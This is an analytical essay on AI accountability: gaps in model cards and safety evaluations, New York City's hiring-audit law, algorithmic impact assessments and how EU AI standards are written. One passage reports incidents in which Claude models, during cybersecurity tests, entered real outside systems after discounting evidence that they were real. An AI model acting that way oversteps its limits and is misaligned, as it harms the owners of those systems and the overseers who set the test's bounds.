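Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 without a model card. Critics said this broke public promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, but put off the detailed technical report until after the 2.5 series became generally available. A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google had called the March version a "preview", and the letter asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports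 Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that its models go through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no system card with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. According to *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*, a spokesperson said the model "is not a frontier model". OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. This reason is coherent, but it lets the company decide which of its models are important enough to need a report.

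xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a public safety report, and didn't answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed. The company had signed the same summit commitments as Google. It later published a card for Grok 4.1, which corrected an error in its earlier reporting, as Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, note.

In March 2026 OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.4, Thinking and Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks that matter to catastrophic risk. It adds that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro. The post also infers that OpenAI hadn't tested Pro for safety, which may be true, but the missing card doesn't establish it.

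Readers of Google's short model card for Gemini couldn't tell why test results were missing. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, gave Fortune two possible explanations: Google hadn't finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or it had finished and was withholding the results until the full launch. The first would be a safety failure and the second a disclosure failure. California's SB 53 now requires a report with each new frontier model, which should at least make it less common for developers to publish nothing.

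### How a complete card can mislead

A model card that comes out on time, has every section and contains no false statements can still mislead readers, partly because the developer usually picks the tests. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and the company compares them on ten noisy tests. By luck, the new model will do better on about five. If the company publishes only those five, the card will suggest that the new model is safer, even though every number is correct.

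The way results are presented can also mislead readers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that some reports describe a model as "above human average" without defining the humans, so readers can't tell whether it beat the average chemist or the average adult. Other reports give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

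A test can also understate what a model can do if the testers don't try hard enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time will usually fail a single trial, but has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

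Small samples cause a similar problem when a card gives a result without its uncertainty. Suppose a developer sends a model 100 harmful requests and it refuses them all. A model that complied with 3% of such requests would still refuse all 100 about one time in twenty, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%, and a popular chatbot with that rate could comply with thousands of harmful requests.

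Benchmarks also saturate, as in the earlier example where every new model completed all ten break-ins. If last year's model scored 97% on a test of dangerous knowledge and this year's scores 98%, the new model might be slightly more capable or far more capable. Once models pass such a test, a developer can no longer use it to argue that a model lacks a capability. A model may also have memorised the answers if the test overlaps with its training data. No company in the transparency index adequately disclosed the extent of this overlap.

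Even a good result applies only to one set-up, and the public record seldom describes that set-up in full. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, and 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of a reply. The paper also examined 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 17% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may exist in documents outside the databases the paper used, but a reader would have to find them.

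Reuel and colleagues found results from more than one party for only 1.8% of the pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings can produce different scores without anyone cheating, so a score from one company's card may not be comparable with a score from another's.

Developers also update models, filters and hidden instructions after testing, sometimes without changing the product's name. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" kept its name through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether outsiders could connect the safety documents of nine companies to the models those companies were serving. Seven of the nine published safety figures, but only Anthropic identified the exact version it had tested. Even in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, some of the dangerous-capability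 scores were the highest from several internal versions. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to describe a danger, but not all of those scores describe the model that customers use.

None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in the card. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-main", a label for a product that changes over time. Customers could select a dated version, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't identify which dated version produced its results. Similarly, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows that some developers state that they ran their final tests on the released version, while others don't say whether they did.

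This is not technically hard to fix. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, a code that is computed from the version's files and changes if they do. An evaluator who records the hash can check later that the model is still the same.

Some failures won't show up in any test before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may rely on outdated information. Such problems may appear only in real use, and reliability tests for agents remain scarce and unstandardised. Even an honest developer can't include failures that emerge only after release in a model card published at release.

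### What disclosure has achieved

Incomplete documents have still been useful to critics. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an outside review based on Anthropic's card. The reviewers objected that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, and that a safeguard lowers the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without the user's knowledge. They thought the card understated how serious some declines in safety were, and they found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They would have had much less evidence without the two companies' documents.

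Outside scoring also seems to prompt companies to publish some information. Companies in the 2024 transparency index released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In the 2025 edition, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of those disclosures to the index. But cooperation was voluntary, and half as many companies prepared reports in 2025 as in 2024.

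Developers have sometimes published facts that embarrassed them. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

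These disclosures are good evidence that a company will sometimes report its own serious failures, but weaker evidence of how much it leaves out. The four incidents don't include one that British government testers reported. The disclosures also show that a developer can be wrong about its own tests. If Anthropic had written a model card before noticing the mistake, the company would in good faith have described those tests as simulations.

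### Reading a card that nobody has verified

In an unverified model card, evidence that a model can do something dangerous deserves more trust than evidence that it can't. If a developer reports that its model completed six of ten simulated break-ins, the model can probably do at least that much, although a company that wants to look advanced might exaggerate. A reassuring result shows only that the model failed particular tasks with particular tools and a limited number of attempts. To conclude that the model can't do such things, a reader would have to know that the testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would, and most published results include too little detail to judge that.

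A reader who doubts a figure could try to repeat the test, but of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM published the code and prompts for its risk tests. Repeating a test may also breach a company's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they studied have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it, while the other five companies have broader clauses about competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

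Suppose a researcher gets permission to rerun the original prompts and finds twice as many harmful replies as the model card reports. The developer may have misreported its result, or it may have changed the model since. Its internal records could show which happened, but the researcher has no right to see them.

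## Do impact assessments change what organisations do?

A model card describes an existing model, whereas an impact assessment is supposed to come earlier, while an organisation can still change or drop its plans. An assessment could therefore prevent harm even if no outsider read it. It is hard to tell whether this happens in practice, because few AI laws have required anything like an assessment for long. The most useful evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring software and from more than fifty years of environmental assessment in the United States.

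### The 2018 proposal

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published an early design for AI impact assessments. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed that public agencies assess every automated decision system before acquiring it. They based this on the environmental impact statement, which American federal agencies must write before going ahead with a project such as a highway.

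The proposed assessment would come before any contract, when the public and elected officials could still object. It would also cover systems that an agency used but hadn't bought. The data company Palantir, for example, gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

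An agency could carry out much of the design with a good form, but some steps depend on other people.

| Step | What the agency can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Define "automated decision system" | Write and publish a definition | Someone to object if the definition is too narrow |
| Disclose and assess each system | List its systems, their likely harms and the remedies | Little, if the agency is honest and competent |
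| Open systems to researchers | Write a plan for access | Researchers with funding, and vendors who waive trade secrecy |
| Take public comments | Publish the assessment and invite replies | People with the time and knowledge to reply |
| Face a challenge | Correct its own mistakes | An oversight body or court that can stop the system |
| Renew, for example every two years | Update the document | Someone to notice if it doesn't |

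The challenge step makes the rest of the process enforceable. If an agency left out a system or assessed it badly, and refused to fix the problem after the comment period, members of the public could go to an oversight body or a court. Without oversight, Reisman and colleagues warned, the assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". They pointed to Santa Clara County in California, where elected supervisors have to approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it. Officials there have good reason to take the paperwork seriously because the supervisors who read it can refuse approval.

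### How a public aim becomes paperwork

Private companies are a harder case than public agencies. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst argues that assessments suit AI because outsiders know so little about it. Only the developer knows which data it tried, what it trained the model to optimise and which alternatives it rejected. But the developer therefore has to do the assessment itself, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did the job well. A regulator would find it much harder to fine a company for filing an uninformative assessment than for filing none.

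Impact assessments can go wrong even when companies act in good faith. Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they appointed diversity officers, wrote policies and ran training courses. Their compliance staff began to talk more about litigation risk and the business case for diversity than about discrimination. Judges then began to accept the offices and policies as evidence of compliance, even where little had changed for workers.

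The same thing could easily happen with an AI assessment. Imagine a lender that has to write down who its new credit model may harm. An engineer suspects that the model rejects too many people from poor neighbourhoods, and thinks a fix would take two months. The lawyers don't want that suspicion in writing, and the product manager doesn't want to delay the launch. In the final version, the company writes that it monitors outcomes across communities and has appointed a head of fairness. Both statements are true, but the company launches the model unchanged.

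Outside assessors might resist this pressure better than employees, but Selbst expects many of them to depend on the companies that pay them and on a reputation for being industry-friendly. His main remedy is for the law to set some concrete minimum outcomes, because companies can reinterpret only vague requirements. But a company with a list of fixed requirements may do only what is on the list, whereas assessments are most useful for harms that nobody has listed yet.

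Selbst cites a study of American trucking which found that firms with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to go beyond environmental rules, but that intense competition left most firms little room to do so. Frontier AI developers are well known and also compete intensely, so it isn't clear from this study whether they would do more than the law requires.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

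Even a diligent assessor has to decide which harms to look for. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, studied the history of assessments in other fields and concluded that an "impact" is a category institutions create to measure harms and act on them. Each field has its own conventions about what counts as an impact. An organisation may choose impacts that are convenient to measure but have little to do with the harms people suffer.

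A companion paper, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021), compared five kinds of assessment, including those for human rights, privacy and public finance, and identified ten components they share. One is a "forum", a body that receives the assessment and can demand changes to the system. Without a forum, an organisation can accurately describe a harm in its assessment and continue to cause it.

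### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor to test the software for bias by race and sex, and publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates that it uses the software. This audit is narrower than an impact assessment, because the auditor calculates ratios and doesn't have to look for other risks. But the law binds private companies and has left a public record, so it is a good test of what such a duty achieves.

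The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no obligations when an auditor finds a disparity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaching this law, though it might well breach others.

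For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

Nobody knows how many of the other employers broke the law. The law applies only to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that uses the software alongside an interview must commission an audit if the software's score gets 60% of the weight, but not if it gets 40%. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see the weights. A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer is exempt, has never heard of the law, or has an audit and is keeping it private. *Null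 Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which researchers can count only the employers that comply.

Employers with bad audit results have a good reason not to publish them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. Wan and colleagues suggested a similar motive for AI developers that publish little about risks. Employers' reluctance to publish bad results may also help explain why 96% of the 386 ratios in the students' sample were above 0.8. Those ratios come only from employers that chose to publish, so they may be very weak evidence about hiring software in general.

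Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every public audit up to early November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of large American companies. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city appeared to keep no central collection. Some employers and auditors had also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool has improved.

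Many of the ratios above the four-fifths line were also uncertain, because the auditors didn't know the race or sex of every applicant. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. It also advances eight of another 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the tool advanced 50 of 140 women, and the ratio drops to about 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often put a tool below the four-fifths line.

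Local Law 144 also illustrates Metcalf and colleagues' point about who defines an impact. Its audits cover race and sex but not age, disability or pregnancy, an omission that earlier researchers traced partly to industry lobbying. A system that automatically rejects older applicants could therefore get perfect scores. In 2023 the federal agency for employment discrimination settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias, which involved such a system.

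### Enforcement in New York

A better definition would have helped, but New York City also did little to enforce its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints from the public, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

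The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the state's auditors reviewed the same 32, they found at least 17 potential violations. They reported that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped. Two years of published audits contained the evidence the department needed, but its staff missed most of it.

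The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. That is a weak defence, because under the law no one has the information to judge how widespread non-compliance is. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

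Enforcement may improve. In November 2026 WilmerHale, the law firm that published *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advised clients to expect a more aggressive department with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. That advice concerns the department's work in general, so it doesn't show that hiring audits will be a priority.

The city's own use of AI, which is closer to what AI Now had in mind, has similar weaknesses. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit found the city assessed AI risks voluntarily and relied on its agencies to report which tools they used. The city's 2026 list of reported tools had a record number of entries, but a longer list doesn't show whether an agency ever rejected a tool because of an assessment.

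### Canada, the EU and Colorado

Canada's federal government attaches consequences to the result of an assessment, which New York's law doesn't do. Under a 2019 Treasury Board directive, a department must complete a questionnaire before using an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. Answers about the system's risks, such as whether its effects are reversible, add up to a raw score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. The department also earns points for safeguards, and if it gets at least 80% of those available, its raw score is reduced by 15%. The final score puts the system in one of four levels.

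| Level | Score | Expected effect on people | Main requirements in the original directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | The system may decide without a human |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | The system may decide without a human, after expert review |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A human makes the final decision; expert review; approval by the department's head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A human makes the final decision; more expert review; approval by the Treasury Board |

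A benefits system with a raw score of 55% would be at Level III, so a human would have to make each final decision. If the department claimed enough safeguards, the score would drop to about 47%, and the system could make those decisions without a human. The department answers both sets of questions itself, so it has an obvious reason to overstate its safeguards. But at the higher levels, someone outside the project team has to approve the system, which is what Watkins and colleagues would want from a forum.

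There is less evidence on how well departments comply. Selbst notes some doubt about how often they complete required assessments, and cites a February 2021 *Globe and Mail* report in which Canada's privacy commissioner said the defence department had skirted the rules on AI. One case can't establish how common this is, but it shows that somebody still needs to check whether the government's own departments follow the rules that bind them.

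There is little evidence yet from Europe or Colorado. The EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and some private organisations such as banks that score borrowers, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and to notify a regulator of the result. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. Colorado dropped its annual assessments in 2026.

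### Fifty years of environmental assessment

The environmental statement that AI Now took as its model dates from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970. Selbst writes that before then, federal agencies didn't routinely consider a project's environmental effects or look at alternatives. The act made them do both, including for private projects that needed federal money or a permit. Agencies could already withhold the money or the permit, so private developers had to satisfy them.

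Courts added a further check, although a weaker one than Congress may have intended. The act set ambitious environmental goals, but in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980) the Supreme Court ruled that the duties it placed on agencies were "essentially procedural". A judge can make an agency redo an assessment that ignored a wetland, but the agency can then report that its road will destroy the wetland, build the road anyway, and still comply with this act.

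Job applicants lack even this limited power under Local Law 144, which gives them no right to sue. A lawsuit can cause delays that are expensive for a builder, so the prospect of one is a reason to write a careful assessment. The expense of a full statement can also encourage better projects. Selbst cites the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen, who argued that firms avoid this expense by adopting environmental practices that regulators have already accepted, which lets them file a much shorter document. An AI law could similarly offer a short form to developers that use proven safeguards.

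Public comment has worked less well than its supporters hoped. Selbst points out that a single round of comments leaves little room for discussion, and that community groups often lack the technical and legal knowledge to take part. Specialists in social impact assessment, a related practice, have found that consultation is sometimes little more than an attempt to make a project look legitimate. They also found that many developers do only enough to meet the regulator's minimum for assessments, because regulators have too few staff to check quality.

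Researchers disagree about how environmental impact assessments have affected decisions. Reisman and colleagues accept that the process hasn't solved environmental degradation, but report that it has been credited with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and the public better informed. Watkins and colleagues cite a more critical study, in which the process helped development projects go ahead, and another in which the World Bank used assessments to make exploitative projects look green. Both accounts could be right. An agency might hire ecologists, move a road away from a wetland and still build nearly every road it had planned. Historical studies of this kind can't show how many projects would have been different without the law.

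AI may be a harder case than roads. People who live beside a planned road can find out about it and object, while a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool may never learn that the employer used one. Watkins and colleagues add that the harms of algorithmic systems are often spread over many people and hard to foresee, which makes it difficult to know whom to consult.

### What regulators could learn from imperfect assessments

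Selbst thinks assessments are worth requiring even if they seldom change the product being assessed. Their other purpose is to create a record that courts and legislators can use later, and he writes in his article's abstract that this goal "does not require full compliance". If a rejected applicant sues an employer for using a biased hiring model, the case may depend on whether the developer could have built a less discriminatory one. The applicant will struggle to prove that if nobody recorded which alternatives the developer tested and why it rejected them.

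A regulator could learn from assessments in a similar way. If it received 100 and 60 were useless, the other 40 might still show which design choices tend to cause trouble. Selbst's argument is good as long as the 40 are reasonably typical. The assessments disclosed in New York probably weren't, since employers with poor ratios had the most reason not to disclose theirs. The argument is more convincing for assessments that companies must file with a regulator, confidentially if necessary. Selbst doubts that this kind of learning requires full publication, and thinks secretive technology companies would resist it.

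Gerchick and colleagues drew ten recommendations from New York's experiment, and their analysis supports a central archive and a standard format for audits. But these lessons are mostly about how to write an audit law. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers still can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced or increased discrimination in hiring.

Selbst defends impact assessments as an interim substitute. He argues that they would help legislators write better rules later, but he doesn't expect them to be enough by themselves. He also takes seriously the objection that legislators may deal with a subject only once, in which case a weak assessment law could use up the only chance to pass a stronger one. Colorado's legislators did return to the subject, but they removed the assessment requirement before the state had built up a record to learn from.

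## Who has the right to write the standard?

New York City's hiring audits cover race and sex but not age because elected councillors wrote the law that way. Voters who dislike that choice know whom to blame. The members of a standards committee make similar choices, but few people outside the committee know who they are. This matters more for AI than for Wi-Fi, where the choices are mostly technical, because whoever writes an AI standard often has to decide how companies may treat people.

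### One hiring tool, two fairness tests

A committee that writes a bias test for hiring software has to choose a measure of fairness and a limit on how much the results for two groups may differ. It might try out its ideas on a tool that has screened 100 men and 100 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants picked for interview | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants picked for interview | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
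| All applicants picked for interview | 45 of 100 (45%) | 31 of 100 (31%) |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule if the committee compares how often it picks men and women overall, because the ratio is 31 ÷ 45, or about 0.69. Among qualified applicants, men and women have the same 80% chance of an interview, so the tool passes if the committee compares only them.

A more accurate tool wouldn't remove the conflict. If the tool picks a share *t* of qualified applicants and a share *f* of unqualified ones, whatever their sex, and a share *m* of the men and *w* of the women are qualified, then it picks *tm* + *f*(1 − *m*) of the men and *tw* + *f*(1 − *w*) of the women. The difference is (*t* − *f*)(*m* − *w*), which here is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, the 14 points between 45% and 31%. It disappears only if equal shares of men and women are qualified, or if *t* equals *f*, which would make the tool useless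 because it would pick unqualified applicants as often as qualified ones.

The developer could instead adjust the tool to pick 40 men and 40 women, including 36 of the 50 qualified men (72%) and 27 of the 30 qualified women (90%). The tool would then pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 1, but qualified men would be 18 percentage points less likely than qualified women to get an interview. It would also pass the other measure if the committee tolerated a gap of 20 points, but not if the committee tolerated only 10.

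There are serious arguments for both measures, and more testing can't settle the disagreements between their supporters. People who think fewer women are qualified because employers have denied them experience may want to compare overall rates. People who think an employer should answer only for how it treats equally qualified applicants will prefer the other measure. They may also disagree about who is "qualified", since a definition based on past managers' ratings would include those managers' prejudices.

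Mueller and Yoo accept that bias benchmarks contain value judgements of this kind, and add that a transparency standard also has to weigh the public's interest in information about a model against the costs and risks to its developer. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, came to a similar view in *Role of Standards* (2024). It wrote that standards bodies hesitate to settle debates about policy and values on their own, and "may not be equipped" to do so. These bodies can avoid the problem by leaving out the pass mark, which also helps a standard last, but then the public can't assume that a compliant company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. NTIA concluded that separate legal requirements have to set the norms.

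Defining "risk" can involve a choice of values. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decided that the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the standard and the Act use different ideas of risk. The Commission's research service, the JRC, explains that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act is meant to protect individuals. For example, an insurer might regard a tool that wrongly rejects one claim in 100 as a small business risk, but a customer whose house has burned down would probably consider that risk serious.

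### How a European standard acquires legal force

Since 1985, many European Union product laws have set general requirements and left the technical details to standards written by private standards bodies. The AI Act follows this model. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the procedure, and the European Commission gave further details in a February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman.

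1. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The requirements cover data, accuracy and human oversight, among other subjects.
2. The Commission formally asks standards bodies to write standards for those requirements. It sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, in 2023 and replaced it with an amended version in 2025.
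3. Experts in a joint committee called JTC 21 draft the standards. They join through their national standards bodies. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to provisions of the Act.
4. The national bodies invite public comments on the draft and then vote on it.
5. Commission officials check the finished standard against the Act and the request.
6. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
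7. A developer that follows the cited standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity". Authorities treat its system as meeting the parts of the Act that the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption moves the burden of proof to public authorities. If the adjusted hiring tool passed a cited standard with a 20-point limit, an authority that thought 18 points was too much would have to prove that the tool still broke the Act. A developer that used its own method instead would have to defend that method.

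Developers may legally ignore a harmonised standard, but few are likely to. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* calls the incentives to follow one impractical for most firms to ignore. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) describes a further incentive for developers of some biometric systems, who can choose to assess themselves, rather than go to an outside assessor, when harmonised standards are available. Most other high-risk systems need only a self-assessment anyway, so the committee's test may be the only one applied to a system before it goes on sale.

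The Commission reviews the committee's work. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the draft AI standards and found several problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. Under the checklist they will use for the final review, standards should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. These two criteria conflict in the hiring example, because the committee would be interpreting what the law means by bias if it set a limit of 10 points, but without a limit each developer would choose its own.

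If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself under Article 41 of the Act. In its February reply, the Commission said it had no plans to do so, although the standards were late and it had not yet cited any for the AI Act. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps issue guidance in the meantime, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

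### Private texts as public law

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which began as an Irish dispute over faulty building stone, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. The Court could therefore interpret the standard. It based this partly on the Commission's control over the process, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work and a check of the final drafts. The Commission has since moved its citations of standards from the Official Journal's series for communications to the one for legislation.

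In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because these standards form part of EU law and people must have free access to the law. The Commission accepts that it must now disclose any standard with this status.

Neither ruling prevents private organisations from writing harmonised standards. *James Elliott* treats the Commission's supervision as a reason to accept the arrangement, and *Public.Resource.Org* gives citizens a right to read the standards. But they have no comparable right to find out which company argued for a 20-point limit. The Ombudsman pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court took no position on minutes,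 agendas or lists of participants. The Commission maintains that it must withhold such papers because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

Outside Europe's harmonised standards, readers usually still have to pay for access. NTIA found that eleven ISO/IEC and IEEE standards mentioned in its consultation cost more than $1,700 in total. That expense is minor for a large developer but probably significant for a tenants' group that wants to check one clause.

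### Who sits on the committee

Critics of the European system object most strongly to the number of industry experts. *Setting the rules of their own game* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 55% came from companies (54) or consultancies (24). In its questions to the European Commission (2025), the group put academics at 16% and civil society at 9%. Almost a quarter of the corporate members came from American companies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

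The Commission disputes that industry dominates. It cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two counts may be closer than they look, because some of the "independents" could be the consultants in the campaigners' count. Both counts may also be incomplete. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, writes of "hundreds of experts" in the process, while the campaigners found only 143. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because the official list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct also restricts what members can reveal about who else took part and whom they work for.

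Headcount is a poor measure of influence. Mueller and Yoo note that large companies often employ specialists who work only on standards. They can respond to every proposal and submit many detailed ones of their own, while a charity's expert may have to fit the same meetings around another job. Because standards are technically complex, someone with less time and training may also not notice that an innocent-looking definition favours one company.

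Berendt and colleagues argue that the AI Act does little to correct this imbalance. Participants must "seek" to ensure balanced representation, and national bodies must "encourage and facilitate" access, but neither duty makes a standard invalid if its committee is unbalanced. They also write that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. In reply to similar criticism, the Commission said that both can formally object to a standard once the Commission has cited it. Both statements can be true, because the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation after an objection. Parliament could therefore object to a 20-point limit but could not remove it without changing the law.

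The EU had a different group write its code of practice on general-purpose models, which covers the frontier developers, and the process was broader and more independent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that independent experts chaired the nine-month process and that more than 1,000 people and organisations took part. Critics still complained that several American developers had privileged access near the end. The final code also lets developers choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate", as long as they justify the choice.

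### What a fair procedure can achieve

The Commission's main defence is that industry has to be involved, both for its expertise and because private companies will be the main users of the standards. Critics don't seriously dispute this, but they want other groups to have enough influence too. The Commission can point to several measures that help those groups.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a country with a member body can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, even if they don't belong to a standards organisation. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, is one of four groups that the EU funds to represent wider interests, along with groups for consumers, environmental organisations and small businesses. Together the four receive about €4.2 million a year for work on standards of all kinds. The small-business group leads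 the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management, and the consumer group has experts in every working group. But the environmental group mostly monitors the AI work from a distance, and the Commission's own evaluation found that long procedures and high costs still hold such groups back. The national bodies also hold the final vote, so the funded groups can argue against a text but can't block it.

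Mueller and Yoo add that companies don't all want the same thing, so a chip manufacturer, a model developer and a small firm that builds products on other companies' models may well oppose each other in committee. They also cite a study in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did, which is a fair warning against assuming that a regulator would be neutral. However, a company that lobbies an agency still needs an official to agree with it, whereas on a standards committee it helps write the text.

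Standards bodies normally work by consensus, which protects minorities less than it sounds because it doesn't require everyone to agree. ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests". Mueller and Yoo give an example in which civil society groups make up 15% of a committee and most of them oppose a proposal. The committee could still declare consensus if nearly all of the other 85% support the proposal and it has made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. They suggest requiring consensus within each type of member instead. Civil society could then block a 20-point limit it thought too lax, but the companies could also block a 10-point limit, and the committee might end up with no limit.

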